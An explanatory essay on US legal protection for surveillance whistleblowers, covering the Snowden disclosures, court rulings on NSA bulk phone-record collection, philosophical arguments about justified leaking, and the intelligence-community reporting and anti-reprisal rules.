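# Legal protection for whistleblowers who expose state surveillance, and who decides whether a disclosure is justified

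## What is a surveillance whistleblower, and what can the law protect?

A whistleblower is a person who reveals wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. A surveillance whistleblower reveals wrongdoing or danger in how a state watches people. They might be an analyst who reveals that her agency collects records it has no authority to collect, or an engineer who reveals that his company passes its customers' messages to the government. This definition leaves open whether the disclosure was justified or legal. Some writers define the term to include the disputed judgment that the disclosure was justified. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, wrote in June 2013 that whistleblowers reveal misconduct or unethical policies "in the public interest".

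Much of what a surveillance whistleblower knows is classified, meaning that a government has formally marked it secret and only authorised people may receive it. A cleared employee, in government or at a contractor, has official permission to see it. Cleared employees who want to report something can usually use an authorised channel, meaning a recipient to whom they may lawfully report. In the United States this can be a congressional intelligence committee or an inspector general, an executive-branch official who receives complaints and investigates misconduct in an agency. An employee who instead gives the information to someone not entitled to have it, typically a journalist, makes an unauthorised disclosure, or leak.

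Most leaks have little to do with whistleblowing. In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014), the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler notes that officials constantly leak stories that flatter an administration, test public reaction to a plan or favour one agency over another. He reserves the term "accountability leaks" for those that challenge systemic practices, and he counts twelve to fourteen of the sixteen US national security cases of the preceding decade among them. He avoids the word "whistleblowing" because US regulations define it by procedure, and using that definition tends to limit debate to what the existing rules already permit. Everyday usage is much broader than legal usage. Many newspapers call Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on US surveillance in 2013, a whistleblower, but the House intelligence committee concluded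 in 2016 that he was not one under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act.

### Job, defence, sentence

The law can protect a whistleblower's job through anti-retaliation rules, which forbid employers from dismissing, demoting or similarly punishing someone for a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that meets the conditions set by a statute, which normally cover both what the report contains and who receives it. These rules do not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

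A public interest defence is a different kind of protection, under which a court acquits a criminal defendant if the public benefit of the disclosure outweighed the harm. Benkler wants the US Congress to create a similar defence for leakers who reasonably believed that the disclosure would expose a substantial violation of law or a substantial systemic failure, took care to limit the harm, and chose a recipient likely to bring the matter before the public. How far US courts already hear such arguments depends on the Espionage Act, the 1917 law that prosecutors use against leakers.

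The last possibility is a lighter sentence. The conviction stands, but a judge, or later a president through clemency, considers the motive or the public benefit when deciding the punishment. Eric Holder, the US attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden, came close to this view in 2016 when he said that Snowden had performed a "public service" by starting a debate but must still be punished. Punishments can vary widely. Chelsea Manning, a soldier who gave a large number of documents to the publisher WikiLeaks, was sentenced to thirty-five years in 2013, by Benkler's account far more than anyone before her for a leak to the press. President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

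A whistleblower can easily have protection from retaliation without having protection from prosecution. Suppose an analyst reports an unlawful wiretapping programme to an inspector general, and a statute bars her agency from demoting her for the report. After months with no action, she gives the same documents to a newspaper. The agency still may not punish her for the original report, but if prosecutors charge her over the newspaper story, the anti-retaliation rule is not a defence.

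Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, fared worse than this analyst. Drake and three colleagues complained within the agency, to Congress and to an inspector general about Trailblazer, an intelligence system that cost billions of dollars and failed while a cheaper one was available. After *The New York Times* reported on a separate programme of warrantless wiretapping, all four became targets of a leak investigation, and the FBI raided their homes at gunpoint. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act, but the case collapsed. According to Human Rights Watch, the four had also faced retaliation for their original complaints, and the law in 2013 let intelligence employees take complaints to Congress but gave them no right to sue over reprisals.

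### Why surveillance is a special case

People don't notice when an agency copies their telephone records, which makes the copying hard to challenge in court, because a person who sues must normally show that the government's action affects them. In early 2013 the US Supreme Court turned away Amnesty International and others who objected to a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government was watching them. The court called their fears a "speculative chain of possibilities". Two years later a federal appeals court in New York let a similar challenge proceed. According to passages quoted in emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015), these plaintiffs "need not speculate" about whether the government had collected their call records, because a leaked court order showed that it had.

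The rules may also be secret. The US government based its collection of telephone records on Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, a provision on obtaining business records. The section was public, but hardly anyone could read the government's interpretation of it, which the digital rights group EFF calls a "secret reinterpretation". A court that sits in secret had approved the collection, the companies were under gag orders, and the few legislators who received reports could not discuss them in public. An insider in this position may be unsure whether a programme is illegal. Her superiors can point to a judge's approval, and she cannot ask an outside lawyer without committing an offence.

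Surveillance whistleblowers also need proof. Many people had suspected mass surveillance before 2013 but could not denounce it for lack of evidence, as the Dutch parliamentarian Pieter Omtzigt (2015) told the Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation, in *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers*. The evidence was classified, so an insider who wanted to be believed had to hand over documents, and doing so is a crime. The journalist Glenn Greenwald likewise argued that Snowden had to take very sensitive descriptions of the NSA's methods to prove his claims. Litigants also face the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government withhold evidence on national security grounds. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main US statute on intelligence wiretaps, does not override that privilege. Yet whistleblower laws tend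 to be weakest in this field, and the draft resolution in Omtzigt's report notes "with regret" that they generally exclude national security disclosures.

### The Snowden disclosures and their aftermath

In 2013 Snowden worked for less than three months in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, an NSA contractor, after earlier jobs with other contractors. He gave a large cache of classified documents to three journalists, Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Barton Gellman, and flew to Hong Kong on 20 May. On 5 June *The Guardian* reported a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA the call records of millions of Americans. The next day *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* described PRISM, a programme for obtaining emails, chats, photographs and documents from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other internet companies. According to CNN's *Edward Snowden Fast Facts*, the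 magazine *Der Spiegel* reported at the end of June that the NSA had bugged European Union offices in Washington, New York and Brussels.

Accounts differ on whether Snowden tried the authorised channels first. He says that he raised his concerns with ten officials and that they did nothing. US officials released one email from April 2013, in which he asked about legal authorities, and the NSA says it found no record of an internal complaint.

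Prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against Edward Snowden on 14 June 2013 and unsealed it a week later. It charges him with theft of government property and with violating Sections 793(d) and 798(a)(3) of the Espionage Act, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Criminal Compl. re: Edward Snowden* (2013). Each of the three counts carries up to ten years in prison.

Within six months of the disclosures, members of Congress had introduced nineteen bills, by Benkler's count, to reform the NSA's bulk collection and its oversight, and a review group appointed by the president had called for extensive changes. In December 2013 a federal judge ruled against the telephone records programme on constitutional grounds, but an appeals court later overturned that decision for lack of jurisdiction. President Obama signed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, and the bulk programme ended that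 year. The NSA later shut down the narrower system that replaced it.

Two appeals courts have since found that the original programme was unlawful. In the first case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the director of national intelligence, James Clapper. Judge Gerard Lynch, in *ACLU et al v Clapper* (2015), described a system that collected metadata every day on calls to and from Americans and stored it in a database for later searches. The metadata included the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The court held that this went beyond anything Congress had authorised in Section 215. The government had argued in effect that Congress approved the programme when it renewed the law. *US Appeals Court Finds NSA Phone Record Gathering 'Excessive'* (Bredemeier and Bowman, 2015) quotes the judges' reply that Congress could not have ratified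 something that many of its members, and the whole public, did not know about. According to the summary in Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the court did not rule on whether the programme was constitutional and did not order the collection to stop.

In the second case, a jury convicted Basaaly Moalin and three other Somali immigrants in February 2013 over $10,900 sent, or meant to be sent, to a terrorist organisation in Somalia. Snowden's disclosures came four months later, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Basaaly Saeed Moalin* (2020). Moalin learned only then of the bulk collection programme that had gathered his records. The appeals court decided in September 2020 that the programme had violated FISA and might have violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. But the judges examined the classified record, concluded that the metadata had not tainted the evidence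 at trial, and upheld the convictions, according to Justia's *United States v. Moalin* (2020). The case history printed with the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Moalin* shows that the court refused a rehearing in February 2025.

These rulings vindicate Snowden's suspicion about one programme, but they help his case less than his supporters sometimes suppose. Neither court had to consider whether leaking was lawful or justified, and neither ruled on PRISM, which a deputy director of the FBI told Congress had helped to stop several terrorist plots.

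Snowden's critics focus on the rest of what he took. General Martin Dempsey, then the highest-ranking US military officer, told a House committee in 2014 that the vast majority of the documents concerned military capabilities, operations and tactics rather than domestic surveillance. Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, first estimated that Snowden had copied 50,000 to 200,000 documents. Other officials later put the number at 1.7 million, and the House intelligence committee concluded that it was 1.5 million. Greenwald has said that Snowden disclosed 9,000 to 10,000, and Snowden maintains that he evaluated each one before passing it on. One can accept that the public needed to know about the Verizon order but still think that taking thousands of other files was unnecessary.

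Alexander said the leaks had done "irreversible and significant damage to our country and to our allies" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). His successor, Michael Rogers, said in 2014 that the damage did not mean "the sky is falling", and in 2015 that the leaks had had a "material impact" on the agency's ability to detect terrorist plots. *The New York Times* reported that Islamic State leaders had studied the revelations and switched to couriers and encrypted channels. The newspaper also exposed an intelligence operation against al-Qaeda by badly redacting one of the documents. The general claims of damage are hard to weigh because they come from the heads of the agency that the leak embarrassed, and the supporting evidence is mostly secret. Human Rights Watch's contrary judgment, that the disclosures had "limited, if any, impact on national security", is not well supported either, because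 it came in the first weeks, before most of the stories had appeared.

Snowden has never stood trial. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow on 23 June 2013, on his way to Ecuador, and the US government cancelled his passport. Russia gave him asylum, then permanent residency in 2020 and citizenship in September 2022. He still lives in Moscow, where his wife and children are applying for Russian citizenship, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026). The US charges still stood when Michigan Public reported on them in June 2023. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Donald Trump came close to pardoning him in 2021 but chose to "let the courts work it out". There appears to have been no pardon since. The government also sued him over his memoir, which he published without the advance review his contracts required,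 and in 2020 he agreed to forfeit more than $5 million from the book and his speaking fees. Omtzigt's report called on the United States to let him return without facing a prosecution in which he could not raise a public interest defence.

### Who might judge a disclosure

Snowden has not been tried, so no court has decided whether his disclosure was justified, but many others have judged it or acted on their judgment. The insider judges first, since nothing is disclosed unless he or she acts. The agency judges when it classifies the information and again when it assesses the damage. An inspector general can judge a complaint that reaches the office. A legislature can judge through its committees, as the House did in 2016, or by changing the law, as Congress did in 2015. A court or jury can try the leaker, and a court can also rule on the programme. The press judges what to print. *The Washington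 Post*, for example, would not promise to publish all forty-one PRISM slides Snowden offered. The public also judges, but without legal force. More than 167,000 people signed a petition to pardon Snowden, which the White House rejected in July 2015.

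## When is it morally defensible to leak classified surveillance material?

### The case against leaking

Philosophers who defend some leaks mostly accept that leaking is a pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a real reason against it, which a stronger reason may outweigh. Eric Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, lists the usual reasons against leaking: leakers break a promise, put national security at risk and make a decision that belongs to elected officials.

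Snowden has conceded that he signed the standard nondisclosure agreement, and that promise matters because colleagues and superiors rely on it. But the weight of a promise depends partly on its content. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Candice Delmas (2015) gives the example of a gangster who promises his boss that he will kill rivals, and who plainly has no duty to do it. A defender of secrecy can answer that the promise exists to stop employees from reconsidering whether to keep a secret whenever they dislike a programme. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls such duties "exclusionary", because they require people to disregard reasons they would otherwise weigh. Delmas replies that the duty to obey the law has the same form, yet people generally accept that citizens may sometimes judge a law on its merits. Her reply shows that the promise has exceptions, though it can still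 weigh heavily in ordinary cases.

Elected governments are also entitled to some secrets. In *Just and Unjust Leaks*, the political theorist Michael Walzer gives the example of the date of the D-Day landings, which the Allies rightly kept from almost everyone. Citizens disagree about how far such secrecy should go, and a democracy decides by giving each of them an equal say through elected representatives. A leaker single-handedly overrides that decision. According to Boot, this is the most common reason for calling leaks wrong, and the political theorist Rahul Sagar makes the same complaint.

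Governments weaken their claim to secrecy by classifying too much. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, J. William Leonard, who then oversaw US classification, testified in 2004 that half of all classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three quarters of the classified material he reviewed for it was overclassified. A secrecy marking is therefore poor evidence that disclosure would do harm. But an analyst can't use these estimates to determine whether a particular document is safe to publish.

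A whistleblower may make the wrong decision, and nobody can take back a published secret. Officials make mistakes too, but they have researchers and advisers, and colleagues who watch them. A whistleblower usually decides alone, and Walzer points out that the public cannot know whether she is "a good worrier", someone who understands what she doesn't know and takes the possible consequences seriously. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has called Snowden negligent about the harm he might cause.

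### Preventing harm and refusing complicity

Richard De George, a business ethicist, developed one of the standard accounts of whistleblowing with engineers and dangerous products in mind. He starts from the duty to prevent serious harm to others. On his view, an employee may go public if the public faces serious and considerable harm, she has told her superiors, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors. She must go public if she also has documents that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm (quoted in Lee 2006, *DeGeorge's Conditions*).

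Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objects that De George's theory doesn't fit the facts. People normally think that a duty to rescue others lapses when rescuing them would be very harmful to the rescuer, but whistleblowers often suffer serious harm. Many reveal wrongs that threaten no physical harm, or harm that has already happened, and they seldom prevent harm. Davis instead proposes a complicity theory, under which an insider ought to speak out when she has good grounds to believe that her organisation is doing serious wrong, and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Defenders of De George answer that Davis misreads both De George's theory and its model cases, such as the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

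The complicity theory suits an engineer who maintains an unlawful surveillance database, since she takes part in the wrong whether or not publicity would end it. Davis could fairly argue that resigning would not end her complicity, because the software she wrote would keep working after she left. The theory applies less well to an administrator who merely comes across another unit's programme, but who may know just as much and have just as good a reason to speak. Complicity therefore seems to give some insiders an additional duty, but it doesn't settle who may leak.

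Ross Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, adapts the argument from harm to intelligence agencies. He argues that they are justified in doing harm only because they protect the political community. An agency that inflicts unjustified harm on that community loses its moral authority over the insider, who may then act on the community's behalf. The usual overseers can't be relied on to step in, because they also work in secret and mostly wait for the agency to bring matters to them. The insider must still weigh the harm of the programme against the harm of disclosure, and choose an audience that fits the problem. The insider should report a few misapplied wiretaps internally, but may need to go to the newspapers about a policy that affects most of the population.

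Bellaby also thinks that leaking can be a duty, and that people who stay silent can deserve blame. The duty is stronger for senior staff and for more severe harms, and weaker the more the whistleblower is likely to suffer for speaking. In each of two surveys he cites, 69 per cent of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire. A junior employee who faces ruin may therefore have a right to speak but no duty to. Over the CIA's torture of prisoners after 2001, he most blames managers at headquarters, who ran the programme and had the most power to expose it.

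Intelligence agencies divide up their work so that few people see the whole of it, which makes it hard for an insider to judge whether a leak is justified. Bellaby credits the insider with enough knowledge to judge, but he also argues that secret organisations distort their members' judgment. When the balance is unclear, he says, she should choose the disclosure least likely to do harm. This is sensible, but his method of weighing still leans towards disclosure. He counts a programme's incidental drawbacks in favour of leaking, but in favour of secrecy he counts only what helps protect individuals and the community. A leak that narrowly passes his test might well fail a differently constructed one.

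### Telling the public what it was not told

Other philosophers argue from democracy. Voters cannot approve or object to a programme they do not know exists, and a leak may repair that. William Scheuerman (2014), in *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, argues on this basis that Snowden's leak was civil disobedience in the tradition of Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Civil disobedience is usually defined as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. Snowden explained himself openly, gave up a comfortable life and appealed to constitutional rights. In Scheuerman's view, he also acted as a last resort, after Congress, the courts and two presidents had failed to restrain the NSA. Scheuerman concludes that the US government owed him clemency.

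Boot sees an important difference between protesters, who leave a policy in force and ask the authorities to change it, and people who publish a secret, who have already undone the decision to keep it. The book chapter *Charting Dissent* also treats whistleblowing as a form of dissent separate from civil disobedience. Scheuerman can reply that much civil disobedience is indirect. Black protesters broke trespass laws to oppose racial injustice, and Snowden broke secrecy rules to oppose a surveillance policy that Congress remained free to keep. But the trespass laws stayed in force after the protesters broke them, whereas the information Snowden leaked was no longer secret. The comparison with King therefore helps explain Snowden's motives more than it supports his authority to decide.

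Delmas calls leaking "political vigilantism" because the leaker crosses the boundary that a legitimate state has drawn around its secrets, to challenge how the state uses its power. In her view, citizens of a democracy have a duty to respect that boundary because they drew it collectively. The duty gives way when the state hides serious wrongdoing or policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should normally try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and must take serious precautions against harm. These constraints apply other things being equal, so a leak that fails to meet one of them may still be justified.

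Delmas's critics can say that her argument begs the question, since voters elected a government to decide what they ought to know. Delmas answers that deference to government has limits here, as it does with bad laws, and that past leakers have responded to gaps in public knowledge that few people would defend. She adds that the risk from deluded leakers is "next to null" if they try lawful routes and guard against harm. That is too optimistic, because a deluded analyst can complain to her superiors without result, choose a reputable newspaper and still be wrong about what the secret protects.

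Boot accepts much of Delmas's account and tries to specify what can outweigh the wrong. His answer is the public interest, but he concedes that courts and philosophers use the phrase without defining it, so an insider has to guess how a judge will understand it. He proposes to count only the interests that people share as members of the public. A leak must serve such an interest, come as a last resort and keep harm to a minimum. A leak that serves no public interest has no defence. If it does serve one, but the leaker skipped other routes or was careless about harm, Boot would normally reduce her punishment rather than acquit her. In *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, he argues against basing a defence on individual rights, such as the leaker's freedom of speech.

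Walzer doubts that anyone can settle in advance whether a leak is justified. He calls whistleblowing "moral risk-taking", which only the whistleblower's fellow citizens can judge, and only afterwards. She is betting they will say that they should have been told about the operation and would have rejected it. This seems unhelpful to an analyst who must decide today, and it seems to make right and wrong depend on public opinion. Walzer partly concedes this. He thinks a detached and fully informed observer could probably judge objectively, but such observers are rare in politics, and if citizens stay divided there is no definitive verdict. He does advise the analyst to try to persuade a superior first, act under her own name, and hand documents only to people whose conduct she can reasonably predict.

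### Must the programme be illegal?

Defending only leaks that expose crimes would be simpler, but that test would have required Snowden to predict a judgment that depended on his own disclosure. Walzer says an insider should certainly break her promise if the operation is "clearly illegal or monstrously immoral". But in June 2013 Snowden could not have known how the courts would rule on the telephone records programme. Two federal judges reached opposite conclusions about it at the end of that year, and the appeals court ruled against it only in 2015, in a case that the leak had made possible.

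Delmas argues that a leak can be defensible when it exposes surveillance that is lawful but unknown to the public. She gives the example of the count of civilian and military deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan that Manning leaked. There was nothing wrong with counting the dead, but the White House had denied having the figures. Bellaby objects that she offers no way to tell what voters need to know from what should stay secret, and that her view leads towards full transparency. He proposes a test based on harm instead, but he holds that violating people's privacy harms them even if they never notice, so his test doesn't require illegality either. Walzer is more cautious about programmes that are neither clearly illegal nor monstrous. He thinks informing citizens may justify a leak about them, but only if there are good reasons to think the mission doesn't need the secrecy and no American personnel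 in the field suffer as a result. He expects these limits to rule out many leaks.

Scheuerman draws a narrower test from republican political theory, which treats civil disobedience as a way to restart a debate that institutions have blocked. On this view, the problem is often a policy that grew gradually out of something quite different, without a majority ever choosing it. The telephone programme is an example. To defend it as constitutional, the government relied on a 1979 Supreme Court decision about the numbers one person had dialled, and applied that decision to the records of millions. The public had also received false information. The Knight First Amendment Institute recounts that the director of national intelligence had inaccurately told Congress that the NSA was not collecting information about large numbers of Americans.

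This suggests a workable distinction between policies and operations. Voters can sensibly authorise their government to spy on foreign powers without knowing whom it bugs or how, but they can't authorise a general policy of collecting their own records if they have never heard of it, even if a judge has secretly approved it. Leaking a lawful programme can therefore be justified when it is a general policy that affects the public's own rights and the public has had no chance to accept or reject it.

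### Must the leaker accept punishment?

King wrote that people who break an unjust law should do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". The philosopher John Rawls made this willingness part of the definition of civil disobedience, because it shows fidelity to law as a whole. Walzer applies the idea to whistleblowers, who he thinks should probably face some punishment even when the secrecy was unjust, because the prospect of it "focuses the mind" and deters the reckless. He thinks the sentence should be milder the more seriously the government subverted democracy and the worse the operation was.

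Rawls's definition of civil disobedience requires accepting legal punishment, so Snowden, who fled, seems not to meet it. Scheuerman argues in his defense that submitting to trial shows respect for law only if the trial itself is consistent with the rule of law. He considers the Espionage Act vague and its penalties draconian, and thinks that a leaker who submits to such a process may help destroy the rule of law. He also notes that accepting punishment is partly a tactic for proving sincerity and attracting attention, both of which Snowden has achieved through exile.

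In *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, Kimberley Brownlee (2016) replies that this stretches Rawls too far. Rawls required a willingness to accept the legal consequences, and the likely unfairness of the trial is irrelevant to that. He also required fair notice, which Snowden didn't give. Brownlee would drop both requirements, because advance notice would have let the authorities stop Snowden, and people accept punishment for many reasons besides respect for law. She asks only that the lawbreaker communicate sincerely, act with restraint and not be evasive. She thinks Snowden met this standard when he revealed his name and took on the risk of punishment and the loss of the life he had in the United States.

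Delmas goes further and accepts anonymous leaks because of what whistleblowers stand to lose. The burglars who exposed the FBI's spying on dissident groups hid their identities for forty years. Walzer disagrees, because a hidden source can keep leaking indefinitely, whereas one who goes public loses access after the first leak. His concern is reasonable, but a leaker's anonymity does not change what the documents show or whether the public needed to see them.

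Walzer has a good argument for keeping legal penalties, but a leaker who avoids them did not necessarily act wrongly in leaking, since the disclosure was already either justified or not when it was made. His sliding scale also assumes that a court will hear about the government's conduct before passing sentence. If it won't, the leaker has less reason to submit. Flight still matters morally because a person who travels to China and Russia with knowledge of secret systems risks letting their governments obtain it, and the assessment of harm should include that risk. Delmas wrote in 2015 that US officials' claims of this kind about Snowden remained unconfirmed.

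### Judging the Snowden disclosures in parts

Despite their differences, most of these writers set similar conditions for a justified leak. The wrong should be serious, the evidence should be good, and other routes should have failed or be clearly futile. The leaker should disclose no more than necessary and take care over the harm that may follow. Most discussions of Snowden apply these conditions to everything he did at once, but the conditions lead to different conclusions about disclosing the domestic telephone records and disclosing the methods the NSA used against foreign targets.

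The telephone programme easily meets the condition of serious wrong, because it collected the records of people whom nobody suspected of anything, under a policy that voters had no chance to consider. Voters expect an intelligence agency to spy on foreign governments, and the bugging of European Union offices, though embarrassing, did not intrude on the general public. Some foreign programmes are harder to classify. Snowden appealed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as well as the US Constitution, and ordinary people abroad also have an interest in privacy. The bulk collection of their messages is morally closer to the telephone programme than to bugging a diplomat's office.

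**Good evidence.** Snowden had genuine documents in both cases, which would satisfy De George's impartial observer that the programmes existed. The court order to Verizon also showed what was wrong, because it stated that the NSA was taking the records of customers in general. A document describing how the agency breaks into a foreign network proves only that it can do so, and readers would need to know the target and the purpose before calling it an abuse.

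Delmas believes that Snowden made no attempt to go up the chain of command, while Scheuerman accepts his claim that he spoke to his superiors. The dispute matters less than it seems for the telephone records, because the president, the intelligence committees and the secret court had all sanctioned the programme in some way, and Thomas Drake and his colleagues had suffered for their complaints. Bellaby reasonably concludes that only the public was left to tell. But approval by elected leaders and their committees counts against leaking operations that target foreign governments, because they are the proper people to judge those operations and their consent is a sign that oversight worked.

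**Minimal disclosure.** A single court order was enough to reveal the telephone programme, but Snowden took thousands of other files. A writer on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva thought Manning "crossed the line" by downloading every available diplomatic cable and giving them to WikiLeaks. Snowden was more selective about his recipients and left journalists to choose what to print. Those choices reduce the harm from taking too much, but they don't explain why he needed to take so much material on foreign operations.

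**Care over harm.** Snowden gave most of his material to established newspapers that edited it before publication, and Delmas calls this manner of leaking "quite exemplary". The telephone story probably did little harm, since one of the federal judges who examined the programme doubted that it had ever stopped an imminent attack. Revealing methods used against foreign targets is riskier, because a target that learns of a technique can defend against it. Bellaby says that agencies adapt, but he admits that they lose money, time and intelligence in doing so. He thinks these losses are justified because mass surveillance violated the privacy of so many people, but that reason does not apply when the method was aimed at a foreign government. Walzer also criticises Snowden for sharing information with the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper that he had no reason to think cared about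 democratic decisions in the United States.

On these conditions the leak of the telephone records was justified. The case for revealing methods used against particular foreign targets is weak, and the case for revealing bulk collection abroad falls somewhere in between. Delmas prefers an overall verdict in such cases. She says that Manning's lack of care may "stain" the justification without destroying it, given the benefit to public debate. An overall verdict may suit a leaker who hands over an archive unread, but it lets the value of one document excuse the release of an unrelated one. If Snowden evaluated each document, as he says, people can fairly judge each of his choices separately.

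## What can a US intelligence employee report lawfully, and who judges the report?

Most philosophers who defend leaking want the insider to try lawful routes first, unless those routes are clearly useless. Suppose an NSA analyst finds her agency intercepting Americans' emails without court approval. She can lawfully get her complaint to Congress, but the route is narrow, and executive branch officials control most of it.

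The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees, but not intelligence employees. The Congressional Research Service (2024), in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*, explains that employees under the Act may take evidence of lawbreaking or gross waste to anyone, including newspapers, as long as no statute specifically forbids it and the information isn't classified. An appeals court applied the Act to a former chief of the US Park Police who had spoken to *The Washington Post*. But the Act excludes the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and several other named agencies, along with any unit that the president designates as mainly doing foreign intelligence work.

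Secrecy can explain only part of the exclusion. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, notes that intelligence employees differ from other whistleblowers because their complaints may involve classified information. But the ordinary Act already denies protection to anyone who gives classified information to a newspaper. The exclusion also keeps outsiders from reviewing how intelligence agencies treat their staff. The analyst can't use the system open to other federal employees, who can take a reprisal to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent investigator, then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order a remedy, and finally to a federal court.

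### The route to Congress

Congress created a separate reporting procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Despite its name, the Act did not forbid reprisals. Thomas Gimble, then the Defense Department's acting inspector general, told a House committee in 2006 that the name was a "misnomer".

The procedure covers "urgent concerns". Under the current text in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, an urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant abuse, violation of law or other problem in an intelligence activity; a false statement to Congress about such an activity; or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. The abuse must concern national security and not be a difference of opinion about public policy.

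The analyst's complaint easily qualifies, because she is reporting a violation of law. A complaint about the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records might not have qualified. A secret court had approved the collection, so an inspector general could have treated the complaint as a disagreement about policy. An employee might have had a stronger complaint about the inaccurate testimony that James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, gave Congress about the NSA's collection. But that complaint would have gone to Clapper, because the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community sends complaints to the director.

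Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, the analyst can write to the department's inspector general. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* reprints the rules for this route. The NSA's inspector general can accept the complaint on the department's behalf and has seven days to pass it on. She can also go to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and covers all eighteen US intelligence agencies. She may include classified information in her complaint, even material she wasn't cleared to see, but this doesn't permit her to take documents home.

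The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, which doesn't require proof that the interception happened or was illegal. The 14 days begin only when the analyst confirms that she intends to report to Congress. Until Congress changed the rule in December 2024, they began when the inspector general received the complaint. ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives the older rule, so an employee who relies on it could wait for a decision that the inspector general doesn't have to make yet.

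The inspector general then sends the complaint to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The head may add comments but has no power under the statute to withhold it. A head with a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary instead. Under the statute, the head decides whether there is a conflict. If every official takes the full time allowed, and the analyst confirms her intention on the day the Defense Department's inspector general receives the complaint, the complaint reaches Congress four weeks after she filed it.

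If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on an inaccurate version, the analyst may contact the committees directly. She must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, what she is going to report, and get the head's instructions for doing so securely. An agency head could obstruct her by delaying the instructions.

The statute makes no such exception for an agency head who fails to forward a credible complaint. The analyst may then tell committee members or their staff that she filed a complaint and when, but this provision doesn't let her describe its contents. Courts cannot review what the inspector general or the agency head does at any of these steps.

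### Reprisals and security clearances

The NSA might respond by demoting the analyst and suspending her security clearance. In 2010 Congress forbade reprisals for complaints to the new Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, and in October 2012 President Obama issued the first detailed rules against reprisals in Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbids agencies to punish employees, or take away their clearances, for telling a superior or an inspector general about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a similar wrong.

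In 2014 Congress put these protections into statute and extended them to reports to its intelligence committees. Section 3234 of Title 50 of the US Code covers dismissal, demotion, pay and other treatment at work, and Section 3341 covers security clearances. The standard of reasonable belief protects an employee who had good grounds for a concern that turns out to be wrong. This matters in surveillance because an analyst may see an interception without seeing the order that authorises it.

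Snowden, who worked for a contractor, claimed that the official channels offered no protection to someone in his position, and he was largely right. DeVine explains that a contractor's employee could use the 1998 procedure, but Directive 19 did not mention contractors, and Congress did not specifically protect them from reprisals until January 2018.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* bars a contractor from dismissing a whistleblower merely because an agency official asks, but allows the dismissal if the official has the authority to order it and leaves the contractor no choice. An agency employee also loses protection if the agency head dismisses them under certain special powers, finds that the dismissal is in the interest of the United States, and has the agency notify the intelligence committees within 30 days.

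The analyst's greatest difficulty is that her own agency decides her claim:

| Stage of a retaliation claim | Most federal employees | Intelligence employees |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Office of Special Counsel | The agency's inspector general |
| Decision on a remedy | Merit Systems Protection Board | The agency head |
| Further review | A federal court | A three-member panel, which can only recommend |

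ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* describes inspectors general as responsible for enforcing the protections. Under Directive 19, however, they recommend a remedy, which the agency head must "carefully consider" but may reject. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community chairs the external review panel and may decline to convene it. Even if the panel sides with the analyst, the agency head can again refuse the remedy. Section 3234 leaves enforcement to the president and gives the analyst no right to sue.

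An NSA analyst can't do her job without a security clearance, so losing it can be worse than a demotion. Section 3341 lets her appeal the loss within the executive branch and, where practicable, stay employed by the government during the appeal. It does not let her sue or have a court review the decision.

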